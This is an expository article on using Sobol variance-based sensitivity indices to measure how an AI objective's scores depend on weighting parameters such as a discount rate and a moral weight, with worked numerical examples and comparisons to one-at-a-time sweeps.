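# Sobol indices for measuring how much an AI objective depends on its weighting parameters

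## Why an objective's weights need testing, and why testing them one at a time falls short

Sobol indices measure how much each uncertain input contributes to the variation in a model's output. Earth, environmental and water scientists use them widely on their simulations. The same calculation works on an objective, a formula that scores each outcome or plan so that a machine or a committee can pick the best one. Most objectives combine several goods, so someone has to choose weighting parameters, the numbers that set how much one consideration counts against another. The indices measure how much the scores depend on those choices.

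The Russian mathematician Ilya M. Sobol published his method in Russian in 1990 and in English in 1993. In the scientific tribute *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)*, Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026) describe the question behind his work as how much of the uncertainty in the output each uncertain input causes.

### Adding up weighted goods

At every time step, a self-driving car's planning module must choose among candidate trajectories. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes the standard practice, in which the module scores each candidate on safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency, multiplies each term by a weight, adds the results into a single cost, and takes the trajectory with the lowest cost. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios. Wang notes that nobody claims the resulting weights amount to a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute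 risk on the road. The weights still affect that distribution, since a higher weight on progress may make the car pass a cyclist a little closer.

Wang also discusses the allocation of donor livers, where one candidate rule ranks patients nationwide by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. The size of the penalty determines how much geographic equity counts relative to transport time.

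Either formula produces a definite ranking for any weights at all, and nothing in the ranking indicates whether a slightly different weight would have reversed it. To find that out, someone has to change the weights and look. (Some systems learn their objective from data instead, which leaves the trade-offs implicit without removing them.)

Two weighting parameters come up whenever an objective covers benefits that are far in the future or go to different kinds of beings. The discount rate, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which future benefits lose value in the calculation. The objective multiplies a benefit T years away by the discount factor exp(−ρT), so a benefit a century away keeps about 13.5% of its value at 2% a year and all of it at 0%. The moral weight, written w, is how much a given benefit to one kind of being or outcome counts relative to a reference benefit. If the reference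 is a benefit to a person and hens have w = 0.1, sparing ten hens a certain amount of pain each counts the same as sparing one person that amount. Neither number can be measured with an instrument, and thoughtful people disagree about both.

Multiplied together, they give a very small objective:

V = w·exp(−ρT)

Here V is the value of a benefit T years away to a being with moral weight w, discounted at rate ρ. In a hypothetical example, T is fixed at 100 years, w could be 0.1 or 1, and ρ could be 0% or 2%, with all four combinations equally likely.

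| | ρ = 0% | ρ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| w = 1 | 1.000 | 0.135 |

The same benefit is worth about 74 times as much in one corner of the table as in the opposite one.

### The size of the spread and its causes

*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two tasks that modellers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely the output spreads when the uncertain inputs vary. Sensitivity analysis attributes that spread to the inputs that cause it. Economists commonly call the first task sensitivity analysis, a habit that Saltelli and his co-authors tentatively trace to an influential 1985 paper by the econometrician Edward Leamer, "Sensitivity analysis would help". Finding that V could lie anywhere between 0.014 and 1 is uncertainty analysis. It doesn't show whether settling the question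 of discounting or the question of hens would narrow the range more.

Both kinds of analysis cover only the inputs the analyst varies. In the example, T is fixed at 100 and the discounting is always exponential, so the results in the table don't show the effect of changing either one.

The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance of the outputs from their mean. The four values in the table have a mean of 0.312 and a variance of 0.160. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.40 in the same units as V, so the typical deviation is larger than the mean.

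The variance can be split up using conditional means. A conditional mean is the average over all other inputs while one input stays fixed. When the moral weight w is fixed at 0.1, the average over the two discount rates is 0.057, and when w is fixed at 1, it is 0.568. These two means would be equal if w made no difference on average, so the gap between them measures the effect of w by itself. Their variance is 0.065, or 41% of the total. For the discount rate, the conditional means are 0.550 and 0.074, and the share is 35%. This share is the first-order Sobol index, a ratio Karl Pearson proposed in 1905. According to Saltelli and colleagues, it is the fraction by which the variance would be expected to shrink if one could fix that input, provided the inputs are independent.

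The two shares add up to 76%. The other 24% cannot be attributed to either parameter alone, and a method that varies one parameter at a time from a single starting point cannot detect it.

### What a one-at-a-time sweep misses

A local method measures sensitivity at a single point by taking the derivative of the output, which is the rate at which V changes as one parameter changes. For the discount rate ρ, this derivative is −T·w·exp(−ρT). At w = 0.1 and ρ = 2%, V falls at a rate of 0.014 per percentage point added to ρ. At w = 1 and ρ = 0%, it falls at a rate of 1 per percentage point. Both figures are correct at the points where they were calculated, but neither describes how much discounting matters in general.

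One-at-a-time analysis takes bigger steps. The analyst starts with every parameter at its default, moves one to its minimum and its maximum, records the output at each, and resets it before moving the next. A global method varies all the parameters together across their whole ranges, often by drawing many combinations at random.

A one-at-a-time sweep of the table starts from the defaults, w = 0.1 and ρ = 2%. Raising w to 1 adds 0.12 to V, and lowering ρ to 0% adds 0.09. Making both changes together adds 0.99, nearly five times the roughly 0.21 an analyst would expect from the sweep alone. The excess is an interaction, the part of the joint effect of two or more parameters that is not the sum of their separate effects. The sweep provides no evidence of this interaction because it never changes both parameters in the same run.

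The ranking also depends on the choice of defaults. With the defaults above, the moral weight looks somewhat more important than the discount rate. If the defaults are w = 1 and ρ = 2% instead, with the same formula and ranges, changing w moves V by 0.12 and changing ρ moves it by 0.86, so the discount rate looks about seven times as important.

A one-at-a-time sweep is enough for some objectives. The planner's cost for a given trajectory is a plain weighted sum, so raising the comfort weight by some amount has the same effect on that cost whatever the safety weight is. One-at-a-time sweeps fall short when parameters multiply each other, as w and the discount factor do, or when the output of interest is which trajectory the planner selects rather than what a given trajectory costs.

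### How much of the space a sweep leaves out

Testing parameters one at a time also leaves parts of the parameter space unexplored, and the unexplored share grows with every parameter added. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) gave a geometric proof of this in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, hoping it would convince modellers.

Suppose an objective has two parameters, each of which can be low, middle or high, with the default in the middle. The nine combinations form a three-by-three grid. A one-at-a-time sweep tests five of them, which form a cross, and never reaches the four corners. *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a work on cosmology, uses this picture to criticize arguments that physics is finely tuned for life, since such arguments typically vary only one of about 31 constants at a time.

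With n parameters, the square becomes an n-dimensional cube of side one. The default sits at the centre, and a sweep moves half a unit in each direction along each axis, ending at the centres of the faces. Every point of the sweep therefore lies on or inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and the ball's share of the cube's volume is a generous upper limit on the region the sweep could represent. The smallest convex solid containing all the points gives a tighter limit. In three dimensions this solid is an octahedron, and in n dimensions it fills 1/n! of the cube.

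| Parameters | Ball as a share of the cube | Flat-sided solid as a share of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.524 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.0000003 |

With ten weighting parameters, then, more than 99.75% of the space lies outside the ball.

It is easy to read too much into that percentage, because no finite set of runs fills any volume, and even a thousand random points are thinly scattered in ten dimensions. The advantage of random points is that they fall on combinations in which several parameters are far from their defaults at once, and such combinations make up nearly the whole cube in ten dimensions. These combinations are realistic for an objective about future benefits. For example, a person who rejects discounting altogether and gives hens the same weight as people would set w = 1 and ρ = 0%. V is largest at that corner, and a one-at-a-time sweep around w =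 0.1 and ρ = 2% never reaches it.

Moving one parameter at a time falls short when the analyst does it from only one starting point. If the analyst repeats the moves from many starting points across the parameter space, the procedure becomes global, and several respectable methods work this way.

### Sweeps in current use

In its January 2009 guidelines, the European Commission told analysts to explore how key parameters interact, which requires more than one-at-a-time testing. The Commission's research centre quoted the guidelines in seminar slides (JRC, 2010) and complained that most analyses seen in practice were local or one-at-a-time. Saltelli and colleagues later reviewed 280 papers on sensitivity analysis from 2012 to 2017, drawn from the most cited in each of 19 fields, and judged that 42% failed to explore the space of inputs properly. They chose highly cited papers because they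 assumed that ordinary practice in a field is no better than its best-known work. This is plausible, but their sample could not test it.

Ignorance of statistics only partly explains why modellers test one input at a time. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) listed several other reasons in a preprint of the same title. Moving more inputs at once makes the program more likely to crash, which is also why global analyses turn up so many coding errors. Modellers trust their default values and dislike moving far from them. When they move only one input, they know what caused any change in the output. And a global analysis done honestly may produce a range so wide, from large losses to large gains, that the client would rather not see it. This last reason probably applies with some force to objectives that contain moral weights, because the defensible range for a single parameter can be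 very wide.

The practice continues in machine learning, on the kinds of parameter discussed here. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (Li, Benosman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, describes a controller for the stage of a warehouse where machines label packages and release them onto conveyors. Releasing packages too fast clogs the conveyors downstream, while holding them back too much makes work pile up upstream. The team trained the controller with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The reward was a weighted sum of an upstream backlog term and a downstream congestion term, with weights that add up to one. A discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, by multiplying a reward by γ for each step into the future.

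Li and colleagues tested the discount factor and the reward weights in separate sweeps. They trained the controller with different discount factors and discussed 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With decisions every 15 minutes, γ = 0.4 places about 84% of the total weight on the next half hour, while γ = 0.8 spreads roughly the same share over the next two hours. After rescaling the estimated returns to make the horizons comparable, they found similar performance throughout and called the controller robust to the discount factor. In the sweep over reward weights, the controller improved steadily as the training data grew when the upstream weight was 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.5 or above, the learned policies were less stable and gained less.

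They report no runs that vary the discount factor and the reward weights together. The robustness result therefore holds for the reward weights used in that sweep, and there is some reason to doubt that it carries over to others. They say the effects of holding packages back are delayed, so the length of the horizon could well matter more under some weightings than under others. Testing three discount factors with each of three weightings would have shown whether it does, and would have taken nine settings, compared with five or six for two separate sweeps.

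## How the variance is divided among the parameters

When w is either 0.1 or 1 and ρ is either 0% or 2%, about 24% of the variance of V comes from neither parameter alone. Sobol's method defines this remainder precisely by splitting the objective into parts, one for each parameter and one for each combination of parameters, and taking the variance of each part.

Hardly anyone thinks a hen's moral weight must be exactly 0.1 or exactly 1, so a more realistic example gives each parameter a continuous input distribution, which is a range together with the probabilities of the values in it. The moral weight w is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the discount rate ρ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 3%, whatever the value of w. With T kept at 100 years, V has a mean of 0.158 and a variance of 0.0303. The ranges are illustrative, so the shares calculated from them are not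 evidence about how much hens or future people matter.

### Splitting the objective into parts

For an objective f with n parameters X₁ to Xₙ, the decomposition is

f = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₙ(X₁, …, Xₙ)

Here f₀ is a constant, each fᵢ depends on one parameter, each fᵢⱼ depends on a pair, and so on up to a last term that depends on all n parameters at once. Every subset of the parameters has its own term, which makes 2ⁿ terms including the constant. With two parameters there are four:

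V = f₀ + f_w(w) + f_ρ(ρ) + f_wρ(w, ρ)

In *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices*, Owen (2012) finds the term for a set of parameters by subtracting from f the terms for all smaller sets inside it, then averaging what remains over every parameter outside the set.

The discount factor in V is D = exp(−100ρ). As ρ rises from 0% to 3%, D falls from 1 to about 0.05, and its mean is (1 − e⁻³)/3, or 0.317. The mean of w is 0.5. Since w and ρ are independent, the mean of wD is the product of the two means, so the mean of V is f₀ = 0.5 × 0.317 = 0.158.

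Averaging V over all discount rates with w held fixed gives 0.317w, and subtracting the constant leaves f_w = 0.317(w − 0.5). Averaging over w with ρ held fixed gives 0.5D, so f_ρ = 0.5(D − 0.317). The interaction is what remains of V after subtracting the constant, f_w and f_ρ, and it simplifies to f_wρ = (w − 0.5)(D − 0.317).

The four extreme combinations show how the terms add up to V.

| w | ρ | Constant | w alone | ρ alone | Interaction | V |
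|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.342 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.158 | 0.158 | −0.133 | −0.133 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.158 | −0.158 | 0.342 | −0.342 | 0.000 |
| 0 | 3% | 0.158 | −0.158 | −0.133 | 0.133 | 0.000 |

The interaction is positive when w and the discount factor are both above their means or both below, and negative otherwise. At w = 0 the benefit has no value at any discount rate, so the interaction exactly cancels the effect of ρ.

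A decomposition like this needs one more condition to be unique, since one could otherwise set the first three terms to zero and put all of V into the interaction. The condition is that every term except the constant averages to zero over each of its own parameters, whatever the values of the others. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) uses this condition to define the ANOVA-representation, where ANOVA stands for analysis of variance. The condition determines every term. Averaging V over ρ with w fixed makes f_ρ and f_wρ vanish and leaves f₀ + f_w, so f_w must be the conditional mean minus the overall mean. The same argument determines each larger term in turn.

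This also holds for distributions that aren't uniform. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) gives a general form that requires only that the parameters be independent and the square of the output have a finite mean. The terms are then unique, except on sets of parameter values with probability zero.

Owen traces the analysis of variance to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie, which dealt with factors on a finite grid. Wassily Hoeffding extended it to general functions in 1948. Sobol arrived at the same decomposition in 1969 while working on numerical integration. He expanded the function in a series of simple building blocks and grouped the terms that involved the same variables. Owen calls Hoeffding's approach an analysis and Sobol's a synthesis. Statisticians now usually call this decomposition the functional ANOVA or the Hoeffding–Sobol decomposition.

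### Why the variances add up

The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair of terms. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. If every covariance is zero, the variances of the parts add up to the total variance.

The terms f_w and f_ρ depend on independent parameters and each has mean zero, so the mean of their product is the product of their means, which is zero.

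The terms f_w and f_wρ both contain w, so they aren't independent, but their covariance is still zero. When w is fixed at any value, f_w is a constant, and f_wρ averages to zero over ρ because of the zero-mean condition. Their product therefore averages to zero at every value of w, and so it averages to zero overall. The same reasoning covers any two terms, however many parameters they have, and mathematicians call such terms orthogonal. The argument requires the parameters to be independent. If certain moral weights tended to go with certain discount rates, fixing w would change the probabilities for ρ, and the covariances would not generally be zero.

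For V, then, the total variance splits into three parts.

| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| w alone | 0.008360 | 28% |
| ρ alone | 0.016483 | 54% |
| Interaction | 0.005494 | 18% |
| Total | 0.030337 | 100% |

Because V is a product, a shortcut leads to the same shares. The squared coefficient of variation of a quantity is its variance divided by the square of its mean. Call this a for the moral weight and b for the discount factor. For w it is (1/12)/(1/4), or 0.333, and for D it is 0.0659/0.1003, or 0.657. Dividing each variance in the table by the square of V's mean leaves a, b and ab, so

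S_w = a/(a + b + ab) = 0.28

S_ρ = b/(a + b + ab) = 0.54

interaction = ab/(a + b + ab) = 0.18

The formula also explains why the ranking of the moral weight and the discount rate can reverse even though the objective stays the same. When each parameter could take only two values, the moral weight accounted for 41% of the variance and the discount rate for 35%, with a at 0.669 and b at 0.580. Letting w take values in the middle of its range halves a but hardly changes b, which is enough to make the discount rate's share clearly larger.

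The main advantage of variance as a measure of spread is that the variances of the parts add up exactly to the total. Standard deviations don't, since those of the three parts sum to 0.294, while the standard deviation of V is 0.174. But variance squares every distance from the mean, so a few extreme outcomes can dominate it. V exceeds 0.5 in only about 6% of combinations, all of them with a high moral weight and a low discount rate, and those combinations account for 53% of the variance.

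How much weight a sensitivity measure should give to extreme values depends on its purpose. An aeronautics student asked Owen, Dick and Chen for a measure that gives extremes more weight than variance does, and they built one from higher powers in *Higher order Sobol' indices* (2013). Someone who cares about the typical value of V would want a measure that gives extremes less weight. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (2008), Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues recommend variance wherever the application allows it, but they note that it is only a stand-in for uncertainty and that entropy is an alternative.

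### First-order, second-order and total-order indices

A part's index is its variance divided by the total variance. In the usual notation, Y is the output, E is a mean, a vertical bar means "with these parameters known", and X₋ᵢ is all the parameters except Xᵢ.

The first-order index is Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The second-order index is Sᵢⱼ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ]) / Var(Y) − Sᵢ − Sⱼ.

The total-order index is STᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y).

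A scatterplot can illustrate the first-order index. Suppose an analyst draws several thousand random combinations of w and ρ and plots V against w. Saltelli and colleagues suggest cutting such a plot into thin vertical slices and averaging the heights of the points in each slice. The slice means for w rise in a straight line from 0 to 0.317. In a plot of V against ρ, the slice means fall along a curve from 0.5 to 0.025. The means for ρ vary more, so S_ρ is larger than S_w. If the slice means didn't vary at all, the first-order index would be zero.

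The second-order index is the share of the variance due to a pair of parameters together, minus the shares due to each parameter alone. With only two parameters, the pair determines V completely, so its share is 1 and S_wρ is 1 − 0.28 − 0.54 = 0.18.

For the total-order index, we instead take the variance first and then the mean. If the discount rate is known, the remaining variance of V is D² times the variance of w, or D²/12. Its average over all discount rates is 0.01385, and dividing by the total variance of V, 0.03034, gives ST_w = 0.46. If w is known, the remaining variance is w² × 0.0659. Its average over w is 0.02198, and the same division gives ST_ρ = 0.72.

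The total-order index of a parameter is the sum of all variance shares that involve it, so adding those shares gives the same numbers. For w, the sum is 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46. If the delay T were also uncertain, the sum would have four terms: ST_w = S_w + S_wρ + S_wT + S_wρT.

Papers use different names for these quantities. Some authors use "Sobol index" for the variance itself, before it is divided by the total, and Owen uses the terms lower and upper indices. Owen attributed both kinds to Sobol's 1993 paper, but the later *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (Hoyt and Owen, 2020) credits the total-order kind to Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli, who first used it in 1996.

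Listing every share soon becomes impractical, because there is one for each non-empty subset of the parameters. An objective with 10 weighting parameters has 1,023 shares. No share is negative and they sum to 1, like the probabilities in a distribution over subsets. Costa, Gadat and colleagues (2026) use this property in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* to estimate all the shares at once. But most analysts compute only one first-order and one total-order index per parameter, which makes 20 numbers for 10 parameters. These indices show how much each parameter interacts with others, but not which ones it interacts with.

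### What learning a parameter removes

The first-order index is also the share of the variance that learning a parameter would be expected to remove. This follows from the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) + E[Var(Y | Xᵢ)]

The last term is the average variance that remains once Xᵢ is known, so the other term is the average amount that learning Xᵢ removes. On average, learning the discount rate would remove 54% of the variance of V, and learning the moral weight would remove 28%.

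The figure of 54% is an average, and learning a parameter's value can sometimes increase the variance. If a committee concludes that ρ is exactly 0%, V equals w and has a variance of 0.083, about 2.7 times what it was before. The variance rises because discounting no longer shrinks the disagreement about moral weight. With these ranges, any discount rate below about 0.5% has this effect, and there is a one-in-six chance that the rate is that low. Learning that w is above 0.68 also raises the variance, and the chance of that is nearly one in three. A discount rate of 3%, however, leaves almost no variance.

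The total-order index is the share of the variance expected to remain when every parameter except one is known. ST_w = 0.46 means that if the committee learned only the discount rate ρ, it should expect 46% of the original variance to remain, which agrees with the 54% it would expect to remove.

### Ranking parameters and fixing them

Saltelli and colleagues match each index to a purpose and advise analysts to decide what they mean by "important" before calculating anything, because different measures produce different rankings.

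An analyst who wants to know which parameter to investigate first should rank them by Sᵢ. The *Primer* calls this factor prioritization. It assumes that each parameter has a true but unknown value and that finding each one takes the same effort. Both assumptions fit ethical parameters poorly. Research on pain in birds might narrow the range for w, but a discount rate for future welfare may have no true value. In that case, "learning" it means that the people responsible have agreed on a value. The calculation is the same either way, and in the example it ranks the discount rate first.

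An analyst who wants to simplify the objective can use the total-order index, STᵢ, to find which parameters can stay at a default without debate. A parameter has no influence if and only if its STᵢ is zero. If the parameter never changes the output, no variance is left once all the others are known, so the index is zero. Conversely, if the index is zero, the average of the leftover variances is zero. Since variances can't be negative, each of them must then be zero (again apart from combinations with probability zero), so the parameter has no influence.

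A first-order index of zero does not guarantee that a parameter has no effect, and an example in the *Primer* shows how badly it can mislead about weights. The output is a weighted sum of four indicators, Y = Ω₁Z₁ + Ω₂Z₂ + Ω₃Z₃ + Ω₄Z₄. It could be a composite index in which experts choose the weights Ω and statistical offices supply the indicators Z. All eight quantities are uncertain. Each indicator averages zero, as it would if the offices reported deviations from a norm, and the later indicators and weights vary more than the earlier ones.

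| | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator Z₃ | 0.046 | 0.229 |
| Indicator Z₄ | 0.145 | 0.723 |
| Weight Ω₃ | 0 | 0.183 |
| Weight Ω₄ | 0 | 0.578 |

All four weights have a first-order index of exactly zero. Raising Ω₄ increases Y when Z₄ is positive and decreases it by as much when Z₄ is negative, so the mean of Y doesn't change. Yet interactions involving Ω₄ account for 58% of the variance. The indicators alone account for 20% of the variance, the weights alone for none, and interactions between weights and indicators for the remaining 80%. Looking only at first-order indices would therefore miss the effect of the experts' choices.

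This can't quite happen in the 100-year example, because the discount factor is always positive and raising w always raises V. But the same mechanism applies to any objective that scores goods as deviations from an average. Sobol′ points out that ranking parameters by their first-order indices is not enough when the indices sum to much less than 1, and here they sum to 0.20.

### How small is small enough

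Few parameters have a total-order index of exactly zero. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) gives the usual rule, which is to treat a parameter as non-influential when its total-order index is close to zero. The error from fixing a parameter at one value can be measured as the average squared difference between the original objective and the simplified one, as a share of the original variance. Sobol proved that this error is never smaller than the total-order index of whatever was fixed, and that if the fixed value is drawn at random from its range, there is a better than even chance that the error is less than three times the index.

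The choice of default can matter a lot within those limits. In the 100-year example, fixing w at 0.5 gives an error of 0.46, the smallest possible. Fixing it at 1, which counts hens and people equally, gives an error of 1.83. This is a larger error than ignoring both parameters and assigning every case the average value of 0.158, which gives an error of exactly 1.

Several parameters that are each safe to fix may not be safe to fix together. Sobol's numerical example is a product of eight factors, two of them influential and six not. Each of the two has a first-order index of 0.329, and their interaction adds 0.110. Each of the six has a first-order index of 0.021 and a total-order index of about 0.04, so someone checking them one by one would probably fix them all. But the two influential factors explain only 77% of the variance by themselves, and the other 23% involves at least one of the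 six. Fixing all six therefore produces an error of at least 0.23. Deciding whether to fix many minor weights in an objective requires a total-order index for the whole group.

### Why the total-order indices sum to more than 1

The shares of variance sum to 1 because each part counts once. In the total-order indices, an interaction counts once for every parameter involved in it, so a three-way interaction would count three times. In the 100-year example, the interaction share of 0.18 goes into both ST_w and ST_ρ, so their sum is 0.46 + 0.72 = 1.18. Total-order indices therefore don't divide the variance among the parameters, and these values don't mean that the discount rate is responsible for 72% of the variance and the moral weight for 46%.

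Hoyt and Owen call the sum of the total-order indices the mean dimension of the function. It is the average number of parameters in a part, with each part counted in proportion to its variance. Here 82% of the variance involves one parameter and 18% involves two, so the mean dimension is 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 2, which is again 1.18. It is 1 when there are no interactions and can't exceed the number of parameters.

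A function with many inputs can still have a low mean dimension. Hoyt and Owen studied a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels, and found mean dimensions between 1.35 and 2.0 for the quantities that feed into its last layer. They took this as a sign that the network uses the pixels mostly one, two or three at a time. Mean dimensions this low also rule out any sizeable interaction among 100 or more pixels.

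### When the parameters simply add

Suppose an objective covers two benefits of the same size, one to a hen today and one to a person 100 years from now. The hen's benefit has weight w and the person's has weight D, so the total is A = w + D. The ranges are the same as before.

| | Product, V = w·D | Sum, A = w + D |
|---|---|---|
| S_w | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| S_ρ | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Interaction | 0.18 | 0 |
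| ST_w | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| ST_ρ | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Sum of the total-order indices | 1.18 | 1 |

In the sum, changing w has the same effect on A at every discount rate. The interaction term is therefore zero, so S equals ST for both parameters, and either column of indices gives each parameter's share of the variance. Conversely, if the first-order indices sum to 1, the objective must be a sum of functions of one parameter each.

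The moral weight of hens, w, is now the more important parameter, although the distributions of w and the discount factor are unchanged. In a sum, each parameter's share depends on its variance, which is 0.083 for w and 0.066 for the discount factor. In a product, the share depends on the variance divided by the squared mean. This ratio is higher for the discount factor because its mean is lower, 0.317 compared with 0.5 for w.

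When an output is the sum of independent inputs, their first-order Sobol indices depend only on their variances, not on the shapes of their distributions. *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) gives the example of a sum of N independent inputs with mean zero and equal variances. Each input has a first-order index of 1/N, even if one is normally distributed and another takes only two values.

An additive objective doesn't have to be linear. A sum of squares is additive, and so is A, in which the discount rate enters through an exponential. The analyst's choice of which quantities to treat as uncertain matters more than linearity. A self-driving car planner's cost function for a given trajectory is additive if only the weights vary. If the comfort and safety scores are uncertain too, each weight multiplies an uncertain score, and interactions appear as they do in the composite index.

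The choice of output matters in the same way. Owen and colleagues note that squaring an additive function creates interactions between pairs of inputs, and that recording only whether the function exceeds a threshold can create interactions of every order. Transforming the output can also remove interactions. For example, the logarithm of V is log w − ρT, which has none.

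## What an interaction between discounting and moral weight means

The moral weight w and the discount factor multiply each other in V, so each limits how much difference the other can make. A discount rate of 3% cuts a benefit a century away to a twentieth of its size, so a change in w then changes V by only a twentieth as much as it would without discounting. If hens have a moral weight near zero, V is near zero at every discount rate. Four combinations of moral weight and discount rate at T = 100 show both effects.

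| | ρ = 0% | ρ = 3% | Fall in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| w = 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.045 | 0.855 |
| Rise in V | 0.800 | 0.040 | |

Raising the weight adds 0.800 to V without discounting and 0.040 with it, a difference of 0.760. The two falls in the right-hand column also differ by 0.760. The interaction is therefore a property of the pair, and can be described either as discounting weakening the moral weight or the other way round.

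### How the horizon changes the shares

The strength of the interaction depends on the delay T. Suppose w still ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and ρ from 0% to 3%. The squared coefficient of variation of w stays at a = 1/3 whatever the delay. For the discount factor it is

b = (x/2)·coth(x/2) − 1, with x = 0.03T

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. Putting a and b into the formulas for a product gives the indices at any horizon.

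| T in years | b | S_w | S_ρ | Interaction | ST_w | ST_ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.067 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.657 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 6.5 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

Over ten years, even the highest discount rate, 3%, leaves 74% of the benefit, so nearly all the disagreement about V comes from the moral weight. The first-order indices of the discount rate and the moral weight are equal at about 69 years. At 500 years, a 3% rate leaves less than a millionth of the benefit, and more than half remains only if the discount rate ρ is below about 0.14%.

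At that horizon the first-order index of the moral weight is only 0.04, because it averages over all discount rates, and at most of them V is close to zero for any w. Raising w from 0 to 1 moves the average of V only from 0 to 0.067. But if ρ turns out to be 0%, the same change moves V from 0 to 1.

The order in which a committee settles the two questions therefore matters. Settling the moral weight first removes 4% of the variance on average, while settling the discount rate first leaves 28% on average, all of it from the moral weight. A committee that saw only the first-order index of 0.04 might fix w at 0.5 and stop discussing it, which would give its simplified objective an error of 0.28. Fixing w at 1 would give an error of 1.11.

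With these ranges, ST_w never falls below 0.25, however long the horizon. As b grows, ST_w approaches a/(1 + a), which depends only on the spread of the moral weight. Nearly all the remaining variance then comes from discount rates close to zero, where w still has its full effect. An argument for a near-zero discount rate is therefore, in effect, also an argument that the moral weight deserves attention.

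An analyst can spot this interaction by comparing a parameter's first-order and total-order indices. According to *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021), a large gap between the two indicates strong interactions.

### The same objective on a logarithmic scale

In the table of four combinations, raising w from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies V by nine at both discount rates, and raising ρ to 3% divides V by about 20 at both moral weights. Measured as a ratio, each parameter's effect doesn't depend on the other parameter, so log V, which equals log w − ρT, has no interaction.

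At T = 100 the variance of log w is 1 and the variance of ρT is 3²/12, or 0.75. The indices are S_w = 0.57 and S_ρ = 0.43. On the original scale they were 0.28 and 0.54, so taking the logarithm also reverses the ranking of the two parameters.

The change can be far larger. In the slides *Transformations and Invariance in Global Sensitivity Analysis*, Plischke (2013) takes Y = exp(X₁ + 2X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables. Their first-order indices are 0.012 and 0.364, and their total-order indices are 0.637 and 0.988. For log Y, the two inputs account for 20% and 80% of the variance, so the change of scale raises the first-order index of X₁ from about 1% to 20%.

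Statisticians call an interaction of this kind removable. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, demonstrates it with 1,000 simulated observations of an exponential output. The interaction between the two inputs is significant in a regression of the output itself but not in a regression of its logarithm.

Psychologists have argued about the consequences since 1978, when Geoff Loftus explained that an interaction is removable if neither input ever reverses the direction of the other's effect. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) warns that such an interaction depends on the scale of measurement and does not allow unambiguous conclusions about the psychological process behind it. The interaction in V is removable because raising w never lowers V. In the composite index with uncertain weights and indicators, a weight's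 effect can reverse, and no increasing transformation of the score can undo the reversal.

A memory researcher may have no strong reason to prefer one scale of test scores over another, but the scale of value matters for an agent that maximizes expected value, because the agent adds values across beneficiaries and averages them over probabilities. Taking logarithms therefore changes the objective whenever there is risk. Suppose plan A is certain to produce a value of 0.3, and plan B produces 0.01 or 1 with equal probability. The expected values are 0.30 and 0.505, so the agent picks B. The expected logarithms are −1.20 and −2.30, so an agent that maximized those would pick A.

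Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every value, changes neither the agent's choices nor any Sobol index. This seems a good reason to analyse V itself for such an agent and to treat the interaction as real.

A logarithm is easier to defend when the question is about ratios, such as how many times as much good one project does per dollar as another. It can also help with computation. Plischke's estimates for the exponential example converged only after taking the logarithm. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015), a study of groundwater lifetime expectancy, used a logarithm because the output varied so widely. This also reduced the error in the standard deviation from 4.7% to 2.6% for its surrogate, a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of model runs. According to the study, the important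 parameters should be broadly the same on both scales. That may hold for many models, but it fails for V at 100 years.

Taking logarithms also requires every output to be positive. Anthoff and Tol (2011), in *The Uncertainty about the Social Cost of Carbon*, estimated the damage from an extra tonne of carbon under nine combinations of ethical parameters. Their estimates ranged from −$0.79, which has no logarithm, to $771.

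V has a related problem at w = 0, the moral weight that some people assign to hens. The range from 0 to 1 includes values very close to zero, which have a large effect on the variance of log w. Starting the range at 0.1 instead lowers S_w from 0.57 to 0.32 on the logarithmic scale, making the discount rate the more important parameter. On the original scale, the same change lowers S_w only from 0.28 to 0.22. Taking the logarithm therefore makes the ranking depend heavily on the smallest moral weight the analyst includes.

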